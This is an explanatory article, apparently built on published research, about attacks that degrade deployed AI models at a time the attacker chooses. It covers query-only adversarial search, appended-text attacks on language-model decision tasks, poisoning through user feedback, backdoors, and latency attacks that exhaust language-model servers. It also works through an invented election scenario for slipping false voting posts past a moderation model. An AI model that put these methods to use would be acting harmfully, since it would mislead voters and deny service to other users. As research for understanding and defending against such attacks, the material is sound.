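# Attacks that degrade a deployed AI model at a moment the attacker chooses

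## What does it mean to degrade a deployed model at a chosen moment?

A deployed AI model is a trained model in live use, such as a spam filter, a public chatbot, or a classifier that decides which posts a social network takes down. An attacker can often make such a model fail just by sending it suitable inputs, and can choose when to send them. A weakness found in March will sometimes still be there on election day in November, when a mistake does far more damage. A timed attack is one that the attacker prepares in advance and launches at a chosen moment.

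The subject has no settled name. It belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven way models work, and most of the relevant results come from research on other questions. The field's standard taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The March 2025 edition, which is still current, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not by the date of the attack.

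### What an outsider can reach

For most models, a developer adjusts the parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) to fit a body of data during training, then freezes them before deployment. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) explains the freeze as a precaution, because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model that used to work. A developer can test a frozen model thoroughly before release, but when Goodfellow wrote, there was no way to verify in advance that a training procedure would keep producing good updates indefinitely.

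A frozen model that always gives the same output for the same input will also repeat its mistakes, so an attacker who finds an input that causes one can save it for later. If a model chooses its outputs partly at random, a single failure doesn't show that the input will work reliably, so the attacker has to estimate how often it does.

An outsider usually has only query access, which means they can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights, code or training data. Vassilev and colleagues list query access as one of six capabilities that matter in attacks on predictive systems. Their list also includes control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code, all of which are much harder for an outsider to get.

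Attackers differ in how freely they can query the target model. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) distinguish attackers who can test inputs on the target and adjust them from attackers who get no feedback before submitting the final input. Rate limits, fees or fear of arousing suspicion may restrict how many inputs an attacker tries. Attackers with the most query access run an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware and can query it without limit, though its parameters stay hidden. Some services return only the predicted label, while others add confidence scores, which show the attacker whether a change to the input helped.

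### Wrong, late or damaged

An evasion attack makes a fixed model give a wrong answer. In the textbook case, the attacker alters an input slightly, so that a person still sees a stop sign but the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. The alteration can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing page detector that had set aside 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Attackers can also use unaltered inputs. Goodfellow describes one who submits ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong, then submits that one again.

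In the NIST taxonomy evasion is an integrity violation: the attacker forces the system to perform badly at its intended job and to produce outputs that suit the attacker. With chatbots the usual means is prompt injection, text that overrides the instructions of whoever built the application. (Jailbreaks, which coax forbidden material out of a chatbot, have a separate heading, misuse. A jailbroken chatbot may still work perfectly well for everyone else, so a jailbreak on its own does not count as degradation.)

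A latency attack can delay a model's answers without making them wrong. Some inputs require far more computation than others, and an attacker can search for them. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks and note that attackers need only query access. They classify the attacks under availability breakdown, which means disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to a system.

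Poisoning damages the model itself by corrupting the data or feedback it learns from. The attacker normally needs to control some of the training data, which an outsider can't do unless the operator trains on what outsiders send in. The distinction between integrity and availability does not quite match the distinction between wrong answers and late ones. The NIST taxonomy classifies poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy across the board as an availability attack, even if every answer arrives on time, because nobody can use a model that is wrong about nearly everything.

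An attacker can build an evasion attack on a surrogate model, which is the attacker's own stand-in for the target, and then try the attack on the target itself. The attacker has full access to the surrogate. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was built for, or on a later version of the same model. This happens often enough that a whole family of methods depends on it, apparently because models trained for the same task have similar boundaries between their categories. Suya and colleagues also describe hybrids, in which the attacker uses a few queries to the target to correct the surrogate, or uses the surrogate to pick a better starting point for the queries.

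An attacker can use one kind of attack to prepare another. Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that an attacker who copies a model through its query interface can use the copy to make adversarial inputs. They criticize most surveys for treating each threat in isolation. That criticism is quite relevant to timed attacks, where the copying may happen months before the harm.

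### Timing attacks and backdoors

A timed attack is different from a timing attack. In computer security, a timing attack measures how long a program takes to run and uses that to infer a secret, such as a cryptographic key. It exploits a side channel, which is a leak through the physical or incidental behaviour of a system, and it can succeed without making anyone's service worse. In a timed attack, when the attack happens matters because the victim needs the model more at some times than at others.

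A backdoor (or trojan) comes closer to this kind of attack. The attacker tampers with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular signal appears in the input, then does what the attacker wants. The attacker can choose when to send the signal. The Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of threats to space systems lists a cruder version in ordinary software, malicious logic that runs at a set date and time whatever state the spacecraft is in. But planting either one requires access to the training data, the code or the model before release. An outsider who can only query the model has to search for weaknesses that training left by accident, and may not find a suitable one. The two kinds of attack need different defences, because an operator who vets every supplier and file may well keep backdoors out but will still deploy a model with accidental weaknesses.

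### Three routes from a query to someone else's problem

A query attacker controls only its own inputs. This is an easy point to lose sight of, because the published success rates are so high. Goodfellow gives a simple calculation. Let a classifier have error rate r on ordinary inputs. An attacker who tries ordinary inputs at random needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake, and can then repeat it for the rest of its m attempts. The error rate under attack is

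(m − 1/r) / m

If a classifier errs on 2% of inputs and an attacker has 10,000 attempts, the attacker needs about 50 to find a mistake and can repeat it in the remaining 9,950, for an error rate of 99.5%. To keep the error rate under attack to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. As the number of attempts m grows, the error rate under attack approaches 100% for any ordinary error rate r above zero.

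But the attacker sent all 10,000 of those inputs. If the model is frozen and handles each request separately, another user who sends a photograph during the attack faces the same 2% risk as the day before, and only the attacker receives the wrong answers the attack causes. An attacker with query access has three ways to make the attack affect anyone else.

The most direct route is a wrong answer that affects other people. When a spam filter misclassifies a spammer's message, somebody else receives it. Goodfellow gives the example of a fake-image detector. Even with 99% accuracy, it may be of little use, because the attacker needs only one fake that gets past it and can then spread that fake widely. The detector may even make things worse, since the public will trust an image that has passed a check more than an unchecked one. A single wrong answer rarely causes a crisis, so the attacker needs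 either one input that reaches many people or a method that works on many inputs.

An attacker can also delay other users by sending requests that need a lot of computation to machines they share. If the operator gives each customer separate capacity, or cuts off requests that run too long, the attacker mostly slows down its own requests and perhaps runs up a bill. Whether a latency attack harms anyone therefore depends at least as much on how the operator built the service as on the model.

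Attackers can use the last route when the model learns from use. If it is retrained on users' messages, ratings or reports, every user controls a small part of the training data, so anyone who can query the model can also try to poison it. Attackers have tried to exploit this in Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Unlike the other routes, this one makes the model give worse answers to people who never encountered the attacker's inputs, and the damage may last after the attacker has left.

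An attacker might also plant text on a web page that a chatbot later reads for another user. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and treat it as requiring control over an outside resource. It can seriously harm others, but it requires more than query access.

### Preparation, waiting and strike

A timed attack has a preparation period, when the attacker finds out what works, and a later strike, when the attacker uses it to cause harm. Most of this division already appears in existing frameworks. Suya and colleagues define query access as the ability to query the target *before* sending the final adversarial input. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, has separate categories for staging an attack and for its impact. Staging includes training stand-in models and crafting inputs. Attackers can do some of this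 offline, so MITRE rates those techniques as difficult to mitigate.

The interval in between gets less attention. MITRE's *Verify Attack*, an entry in the same catalogue, describes an adversary who tests an attack through a model's public interface or on an offline copy and, once sure it works, can carry it out "at a later time of their choosing". Such a test may be hard to detect because it can take very few queries, or none on the live system if the adversary has a copy. The entry is probably the plainest description of a timed attack in any standard reference, but it is only one paragraph long and includes no data.

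How discreetly an attacker can prepare depends on the setting. Goodfellow contrasts the fake-image detector with a guarded door that uses face recognition. An attacker can test the image detector at no risk by uploading candidates from several anonymous accounts and watching which ones it flags. To test patterned glasses on the guarded door, the attacker has to walk up to it, and a guard may arrest them on the first failure. But if the same face-recognition product is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and test glasses at home until a pair works, then go to the door only once.

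An attacker who waits risks the operator replacing the model or fixing the weakness first. The best day to attack therefore depends on how long the model will stay deployed, as well as how much the attacker could gain that day and whether the attack would still work after its first use. Goodfellow mentions that a fuller analysis could account for how long a classifier stays in use before it is replaced, but he leaves this out to keep his examples simple.

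### An invented example: a moderation model before an election

A hypothetical social network, with made-up numbers, uses a model to decide which posts to remove. The model handles 100 posts a second and errs on 2% of them. Human reviewers check a random 1% of its decisions. The operator replaces the model with a new version every 30 days. An attacker can post and see which posts stay up, and needs two days to prepare against a new version. An election is coming, and both the operator and the attacker know the date.

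| Quantity | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the model judges | 100 | 8,640,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 2 | 172,800 |
| Decisions people check | 1 | 86,400 |
| Wrong decisions among those checked | 0.02 | 1,728 |

The two days represent the time an attacker needs to find a reliable way to get false claims about where and when to vote past the model, in many different wordings. At a 2% error rate, the attacker would find some mistake after about 50 posts, but a random mistake is not much use for this purpose.

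Suppose the attack succeeds. On election day, one of the 100 posts the model checks each second comes from the attacker, and the model wrongly allows every one of the attacker's posts. It also makes an average of 1.98 mistakes a second on the other 99 posts, so its overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.98%. The error rate on other people's posts is still 2%, but readers see 86,400 more pieces of false voting information that day.

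That attack takes the route of causing wrong answers that affect others. The example extends to the other routes if we add a shared queue, where posts that take a long time to judge delay everyone else's, or a rule that the next version learns from users' complaints. The release schedule matters in every variant. If the attacker needs two days to prepare in each 30-day cycle, they have a working method for at most 28 days, and they start each cycle without one unless the old method works on the new version. An operator who knows the election date can schedule releases to choose which part of the cycle it falls in.

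## What can an attacker with only query access prepare in advance?

In the moderation example, the attacker had two days to find a way past the model. Whether that is more than enough time depends on what the attacker needs to have ready by election day. Finding a single mistake by the model takes only about 50 tries. Finding thousands of different mistakes takes far more, and so does finding a method that works on whatever the attacker decides to write that morning.

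### Trying ordinary inputs until one fails

The cheapest preparation takes no skill. It is the attack behind Goodfellow's calculation, which he adopts from earlier work by Gilmer and colleagues and calls the test-set attack: find one mistake among ordinary inputs, then repeat it. His average of 1/r tries follows from the error rate r. If the attacker picks inputs independently, the chance that the first mistake comes on try n is

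(1 − r)^(n − 1) × r

and the average value of n is 1/r. The other m − 1/r inputs are all copies of that mistake, which gives the error rate (m − 1/r)/m, or 99.5% in his example.

An attacker with a deadline has to plan for more tries than the average. If the model's error rate is r, the chance of finding no mistakes in n tries is (1 − r)^n. At a 2% error rate, finding a mistake takes 50 tries on average, but the chance of finding none in 50 tries is still 36%. That chance falls to about 5% after 150 tries and 1% after 228. An attacker who wants to be 99% sure of finding a mistake therefore needs between four and five times the average, which is still a small number of queries for most services.

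A timed attack is slightly worse for the operator than the formula suggests, because the formula counts the search queries together with the copies. If the attacker searches in March and attacks in November, every input the attacker sends in November is a copy, and the model gets all of them wrong unless the operator has changed it since March.

Goodfellow shows that choosing answers partly at random gives a model little protection if the odds of each answer stay fixed. Once the attacker finds an input for which the right answer isn't the model's most likely one, submitting it repeatedly produces errors at least half the time.

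It is harder to decide which error rate to put into the formula. The 2% in the moderation example is an average over all posts, and it includes harmless posts that the model wrongly removes, which don't help this attacker. The relevant rate is how often the model allows false claims about voting. If it misses only 0.5% of those, the average search takes 200 tries instead of 50. Goodfellow's two examples also differ in which errors the attacker can use. Someone who wants to hurt a political cause with a fake image has many images to choose from and can use any that passes. A group that wants to get past face recognition at a guarded door needs a member whose face happens to fool the system and who can also do the job inside.

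### Searching with scores or with labels only

An attacker who can't wait for a natural mistake can alter the input they want to use until the model fails. Most research on this concerns images, where a limit on the size of the alteration keeps the picture recognisable. With a limit of 0.05, for example, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by at most 0.05.

If the service returns scores, the attacker can track the margin between the model's top two answers. A simple search makes a small random change to the input and keeps it only if the margin shrinks. Other methods try many tiny changes, estimate from the results which direction reduces the margin fastest, and move the input that way. In both cases the attacker learns something from nearly every query, even though the label doesn't change until the end.

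If the service returns only labels, an attacker learns nothing from most small changes to the input. Attackers therefore usually start with a change large enough to flip the label, then look for smaller ones that still do. Each query reveals only whether the label flipped. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), attackers who see scores may need only dozens of queries, while those who see only labels need thousands. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, call the number of queries needed for label-only search "prohibitive" and a major obstacle to its practical use.

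The gap looks much smaller in the latest measurements. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) ran score-based searches on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran label-only searches on 200 images per test. Both allowed 1,000 queries per image and a change of at most 0.05 in the tests below.

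| Target model | What the attacker sees | Success | Average queries per success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | Scores | 99.5% | 134 | Javeri and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, undefended | Label only | 97.5% | 131 | Liu and colleagues |
| CLIP (ViT-H-14), undefended | Label only | 78.5% | 186 | Liu and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, scores altered as a defence | Altered scores | 33.8% | 257 | Javeri and colleagues |

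On ResNet-50, a long-established image classifier, hiding the scores barely increased the number of queries an attacker needed. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different images and different numbers of them. But the label-only search succeeded on 66% of images within 100 queries, while HSJA, an older label-only method in the same test, succeeded on 20.5% within 1,000. This result disagrees with that of Xu and colleagues partly because they look for the smallest change that flips the label, which takes many queries. Liu and colleagues stop once the change is within a set limit, and an attacker who only needs a picture to look normal can stop there too.

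ResNet-50 is an easy target, though. CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text, took more queries to fool, and the attack reached 98% success only with a budget of 15,000. Against an ImageNet model whose developers had trained it on attacked images, the label-only search succeeded about half the time within 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services and changed the top label on 75% to 100% of images, using about 20 queries on average. All these tests count any wrong label as a success, but a labelling service may have several reasonable names for the same picture, so some of the changes may be trivial. This problem doesn't arise for a moderation model with two possible answers, because the only wrong answer for a false post is to allow it.

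Operators can also return misleading scores. The defence that Javeri and colleagues propose shifts the returned probabilities to steer an attacker who follows them in an unhelpful direction. On ViT-B/16, another image classifier, it cut the success of the strongest search from 97.9% to 33.8%, and two searches adapted to get around such defences did no better. However, an attacker preparing months ahead may not care which images succeed. If every failed attempt uses all 1,000 of its queries, each success takes roughly 2,200 queries, and such an attacker might well be willing to make that many. The defence also never changes the top label, since that would make the model less accurate, so it has no effect on an attacker who ignores the scores and searches by label.

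A service that hides its scores may still leak them through its response times. In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied YOLOv3, a model that finds objects in pictures. It first proposes many overlapping boxes and then merges them. Merging takes longer when there are more boxes, and the number of boxes rises with the model's confidence. In their tests, the correlation between merging time and the number of boxes was 0.83, and it was only slightly weaker when they measured over a network. Using response times in place of scores, they hid objects from the detector with smaller alterations than a label-only attack needed. This method would help an attacker prepare alterations to use at a chosen moment. The leak depends on the merging step, which many models don't have, and an operator can reduce it by making every answer take the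 same time.

Some services return scores for only the few most likely labels. Suya and colleagues found that attacks on these services did worse than label-only attacks, even though the scores give an attacker more information and the team had built a better attack for this case. The result shows how little work researchers had done on the case, not that such services are safer, because an attacker can always ignore the scores and use a label-only attack.

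### Doing the work offline

Sometimes the attacker gets no feedback before the attack. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware writer who has to get past a victim's scanner but cannot query it. The attacker can only work on surrogate models and hope that the result transfers to the scanner.

How well this works depends mostly on how similar the surrogate is to the target. Liu and colleagues note that surrogates help much less when the two models have different architectures or were trained on different kinds of data. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a small test on 100 images in which an attack built on a surrogate fooled the target in 29% of runs, compared with 10% for an attack that used only score queries. Both figures are low partly because the image generator kept pulling each picture back towards its original class.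 Combining surrogates with queries is still reasonable, and a patient attacker can do most of the surrogate work first and save the queries for corrections.

Offline work also benefits from time, but published comparisons tend to hide this because researchers usually give each transfer attack the same number of optimisation steps. When Suya and colleagues gave each attack the same amount of time instead, the faster ones could run for more steps and some reached higher success rates. Their comparison better fits an attacker who is waiting for a known date and is limited by time rather than steps.

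*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) divides the attacker's time into an offline budget, spent before seeing the input to be altered, and an online budget, spent afterwards. A conventional attack does all its work online and starts from scratch on each input. A universal perturbation, which is a single alteration meant to work on many inputs, is prepared entirely offline, but it succeeds less often than an alteration made for one input.

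ROOM is a compromise between these extremes. The attacker uses a batch of sample images to find an alteration that tends to push one class of image towards another, then starts from that alteration when the real image arrives. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with alterations limited to 0.03, this method reached 60% success while keeping up with 200 images a second. Without this preparation, the attack reached the same success rate at only 1.4 images a second.

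That result is several years old, and it assumed full access to the model's parameters. An attacker with only query access would have to do the offline part on a surrogate model, without knowing how well the results would carry over to the target. Separating the offline and online budgets is still useful because it shows which attackers need to work fast during the attack. Someone attacking a live camera feed can't know the exact frames beforehand and needs some online time, whereas someone posting false claims about voting writes the posts themselves and can finish them all weeks ahead.

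### Sixteen decision tasks

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, which are closer than image classifiers to the moderation model in the example. Decision models read text and choose an answer from a fixed menu, giving a probability for each option. Businesses use them to route complaints, rank software vulnerabilities or sort contract clauses. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a security company with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses.

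The experiment used 240 text records, 15 from each of 16 tasks, and each wrong answer to a record served as a target. This gave 990 record-target pairs for each of seven models. The attacker could only add text to the end of one field, such as the complaint or clause the attacker would have written anyway, and could not change the original text, the question or the answer options. A separate language model drafted possible additions, and the search kept those that moved the attacked model's probabilities towards the target, using at most 256 calls per pair. An attack counted as successful only if a fresh call to the attacked model also returned the target answer.

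The table gives results for the seven models. The attack figures cover only records that the model answered correctly without an attack. The "fixed texts" are nine ready-made additions that the researchers tried once each, without any search.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Success with fixed texts | Success with guided search | Records where the attacker could force every wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
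| JEV 1.14 | 99.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| JEV 1.13 | 98.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 8.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 16.1% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 9.9% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 20.9% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Depending on the model, a successful search took a median of 17 to 72 calls and cost between 0.2 and 2 US cents. The searches against all seven models cost $32.27 in total. A model's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted how well it resisted the search. For example, clef and gpt-6-luna are almost equally accurate, but the search succeeded 19 percentage points more often on gpt-6-luna.

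Many businesses accept a decision automatically if the model's probability is high enough and send the rest to a person. With that threshold at 0.85, even failed attacks lowered the probability below it for between 66% and 91% of the confident decisions they targeted. An attacker who can't get the answer they want could therefore still swamp the reviewers, and could choose a day when they are already busy.

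It is less clear how much the returned probabilities contributed. Birur and colleagues did not run the same search with labels only, so the gain over the fixed texts combines the effects of feedback, better-tailored text and many more attempts. The closest test is gpt-6-luna, which they also attacked through an ordinary chat interface that returns no probabilities. Through that interface, the attacker had to ask each question nine times and count the answers. Success fell from 88.2% to 76.5%, and each success cost about seven times as much. The two interfaces differ in other ways, including their hidden instructions, but the result suggests that withholding probabilities makes the attack more expensive without preventing it.

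The study assumes slightly more access than most real attackers would have. A customer who files a complaint learns at best where it went, and never sees the probabilities. To prepare this way, they would need their own account with the same model provider and a good guess at the operator's question and menu. Even then, an addition that works on their copy may fail on the real system. Of the additions that worked on gpt-6-luna through one interface, only 28% still worked when replayed through the chat interface. So the success rates apply best to an attacker who can query the deployed system itself, or something very close to it.

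### Using the stock on election day

Suppose the attacker on the social network arrives on election day with a stock of false posts that got past the model in testing, and that these make up 10% of the day's traffic. The model errs on 2% of everyone else's posts and on all of the attacker's, so the overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%

That is almost six times the usual rate, or 11.8 wrong decisions a second instead of 2. The error rate on other people's posts stays at 2%.

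But 10% of the traffic is 10 posts a second, or 864,000 over the day. If the network lets each account post 50 times a day, the attacker needs 17,280 accounts. Creating or buying them costs money, and the attacker must replace any that the network suspends during testing.

How much the attacker has to prepare depends mostly on whether they can send the same post twice. If they can, 50 tries are enough on average, as in the test-set attack. If the network blocks exact copies, every attack post has to be a different mistake, and at 50 tries each the attacker would need 43.2 million test posts. Sending those in two days would take 250 posts a second, on a network that handles 100. Guided search wouldn't change the total much, because the searches described above also take from 17 to a few hundred queries per input.

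Fees alone would not prevent an attack on this scale, since 864,000 separate successes would cost between $1,700 and $17,400 at the prices in the *JevBreak* tests. The obstacle is the number of queries, so an attacker planning a large strike needs a method that carries over from one wording to the next, or a single post that many people will share. The published query counts are a poor guide to how many queries it would take to find such a method, because most of the tests attack each image or record separately, and Birur and colleagues did not try additions meant to work on many records at once.

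Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the field as a whole assumes too much in attackers' favor, and that published attacks tend to start with free access to the model and skip the work of getting it unnoticed. One example is an attack on a hospital system that flags improper access to patient records. The attack assumed that a member of staff could see the detector's inner workings and also knew about 24,700 of the access requests made in a week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in that time.

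Their objection is strongest against attacks that need many queries, and the number of queries needed per input has since fallen. Birur and colleagues point out that 60 calls spread over a day can look like ordinary use. Whether an operator notices therefore depends heavily on how many inputs the attacker wants. An attacker can probably prepare one good input within normal rate limits, but preparing a large and varied stock requires sending traffic that looks unusual or doing the work on a copy of the model.

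The inputs must also still do what the attacker wants once they get through. With images, the limit on alterations more or less guarantees this, since the picture looks the same to a person, but text has no such guarantee. The additions in the *JevBreak* tests openly state the answer the attacker wants, which doesn't matter if only a machine reads the record but looks very odd at the bottom of a public post. Rewording has a different drawback, because a false claim about polling hours that is vague enough to get past the model will also mislead fewer voters.

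## How can costly queries slow a shared service at a chosen time?

To delay a service, an attacker only needs inputs that make the model do far more work than usual, and enough of them to hold up other people using the same machines. They don't have to fool a reader or find thousands of different mistakes.

An ordinary flooding attack overwhelms a service through the number or size of its requests, and operators can limit both. A latency attack can use a modest number of normal-sized requests, because each one takes much more work to answer than it appears to. In a September 2026 survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues compare such attacks to an older kind, in which a short and valid input makes an ordinary program run very slowly. They measure the effect with an amplification factor, the resources used to process the attacker's input divided by the median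 for comparable ordinary inputs. The model's answer may well stay correct, so an operator who monitors only accuracy can miss the attack.

### Where the extra work comes from

Researchers have studied object detectors more than any other target. Many detectors, including the YOLOv3 model described earlier, propose overlapping boxes and then merge them. In common implementations, the merging work grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. An attacker can alter an image so that the detector proposes thousands of empty boxes. One alteration in *Phantom Sponges* (2022) sent about 20,000 boxes to the merging step.

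These attacks transfer poorly between models. In *Phantom Sponges*, an alteration made for YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, and *Overload* (2023) reports no transfer even between models in the YOLOv5 family. Both teams also tried building one alteration against several models at once, but the attacker then has to guess which models to include.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) re-tested four of these attacks, including the two above, on 15 YOLO models. According to Gu and colleagues, none of the four transferred between versions or sizes, and alterations meant to work on any image failed on images from a different collection. The detectors also cap the number of boxes they pass on, at 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. On a graphics processor (GPU), merging that many boxes stayed within the time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds that the team considered. On an ordinary processor,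 merging could take 2 seconds for YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second for YOLOv8. The team got these results by timing the merging step on artificial boxes, and did not run every attack on every machine.

Other networks save work by adapting their computation to the input. A network with early exits stops after a few layers if it is already confident, so an attacker can make it run every layer by keeping its confidence low. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2021) tried this on a network that ran its first layers on a small device and the rest on a cloud server. Nearly all the attacked images went to the cloud, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds on both image collections. Gu and colleagues point out that this was 22 times the normal delay on one collection but only 1.5 times on the other, where far fewer images had exited early before the attack.

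In one of the field's best-known results, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) introduced "sponge examples", inputs that increase the time and energy a model uses. On language models, they often raised both about thirtyfold, and they made one cloud translation service take 6 seconds to respond instead of 1 millisecond. The effect on image models was weaker. When te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested image classifiers, they measured at most about 3% more energy use and could not reproduce the original results.

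An attacker can add more work per query when the target is a language model, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token takes another pass through the model. The answer ends when the model produces a stop signal or reaches the operator's limit, so an input that delays the stop signal can multiply the work. The work can grow further in models that reason at length before answering. In one attack that Gu and colleagues describe, prompts led to about 19,000 reasoning tokens on average, and the outputs were six to seven times as long as those for ordinary queries.

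The operator's limit on answer length also caps the amplification factor. If ordinary answers average 500 tokens and the limit is 4,000, an attacker can make them at most eight times as long.

### Finding long answers with queries alone

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that produce long replies, using query access only. Their attacker sends a short prompt, counts the tokens in the reply and uses that count to choose the next prompts. They tested eight language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and capped each answer at 4,096 tokens. The search could reach the cap with a budget of about 10,000 tokens on four of the models, and within 100,000 on the others. At the providers' prices, a search cost about 2 US cents on DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents on an OpenAI model.

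The prompts work mostly on the model they were made for. Li and colleagues took prompts made for a small DeepSeek model based on Meta's Llama family and tried them on other Llama models. The answers stayed below 800 tokens. The prompts worked much better on models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data. If the same pattern holds across versions of one model, a prompt prepared months earlier could still work after an update that kept the fine-tuning data, but might well fail after one that replaced it.

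Li and colleagues made only limited trial queries to commercial services and measured the damage on private servers. In one test, they ran a small DeepSeek model on four consumer GPUs and sent it 10 prepared prompts a minute, which they describe as a typical limit for commercial services. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long. At first, each prompt added about four minutes of computation. After eight minutes and 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed.

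Lowering the output limit to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the service still slowed down considerably at 256. Only a limit of 128 kept it stable. Li and colleagues conclude that output limits are a poor defence, but the result may have more to do with their server's limited capacity. Ten answers of 256 tokens a minute come to about 43 tokens a second, and a server that can't keep up with that would also struggle with ten ordinary users who each ask one question a minute. The test is good evidence that an attacker can easily bring down a small self-hosted server, but it provides little evidence about large commercial services.

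### The same attack at peak and quiet hours

How much harm costly queries do also depends on how busy the service already is. Consider a single server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive independently at an average rate λ, and S is the time that a request takes. The load, λ × E[S], is the fraction of time that the server is busy, where E[S] is the average of S. A standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average time a request waits before the server starts on it:

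mean wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − load))

Because S is squared, a request that takes 20 times as long as usual adds 400 times as much to E[S²].

Suppose normal requests take 1 unit of time, and the attacker replaces 2% of them with requests that take 20. The number of requests stays the same, but

E[S] = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38

E[S²] = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 400 = 8.98

| | Peak (λ = 0.7) | Quiet (λ = 0.35) |
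|---|---|---|
| Load without attack | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Mean wait without attack | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Load under attack | 0.966 | 0.483 |
| Mean wait under attack | 92 | 3.0 |
| Increase in mean wait | 79 times | 11 times |

The attack raises E[S²] about ninefold in both periods, so the difference comes from the spare capacity, 1 − load. The attack uses up about a fifth of it in the quiet period and almost nine-tenths at the peak. If the peak arrival rate were 0.73 instead of 0.7, the load would exceed 1 and the queue would keep growing until the attack stopped.

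An attacker could also raise the peak load to 0.966 by flooding the service with normal requests. That would take 38% more traffic, and the mean wait would reach only about 14 units, because no single request would hold up the queue for long.

The formula describes a queue that has settled, which takes thousands of units when the load is this close to 1. If a unit is one second, an attacker needs a peak that lasts for hours to get the full effect, and an attack of a few minutes would cause much shorter waits. The backlog also outlasts the attack, since at the peak arrival rate the server would need about 300 units to clear 92 units of waiting work.

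### How batching changes the result

Large services have many servers, so one long request rarely holds up everyone. If 16 servers share a queue and receive 16 times the peak traffic, the mean wait under the same attack is about 5 units instead of 92, by a standard approximation. But the load is still 0.966, so a little more traffic would overwhelm them too.

Language-model services can also use continuous batching, in which the GPU works on many answers at once, adds a token to each at every step, and starts a waiting request as soon as another finishes. Wang, Fan and colleagues (*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, 2026) measured how well this protects other users of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The batch had room for 16 requests, and between half and three-quarters of the traffic consisted of attack requests designed to produce the longest possible answers.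 Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly.

This protection lasts only while the GPU has spare memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token of each unfinished answer, so long answers take up more and more memory. When the request at the front of the queue doesn't fit, vLLM by default admits nothing behind it, even if a shorter request would fit. It may also evict a running request and later recompute that request's stored results. The service then starts to behave like the single queue above.

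Wang and colleagues built an attack that exploits these two rules. The attacker fills the memory with long answers, then adds just enough small requests to keep it full. Everyone's answers slow down as the memory fills, so the attacker can estimate how full it is from how quickly their own answers arrive.

The table shows how long other users waited, on average, for their first token on a single GPU. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack are earlier attacks that make a model produce long outputs. The team sent these attacks at fixed intervals, regardless of the state of the memory.

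| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Memory attack, plain text | Memory attack with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 1.80 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s | 35.95 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 3.46 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s | 104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 1.07 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s | 16.08 s |

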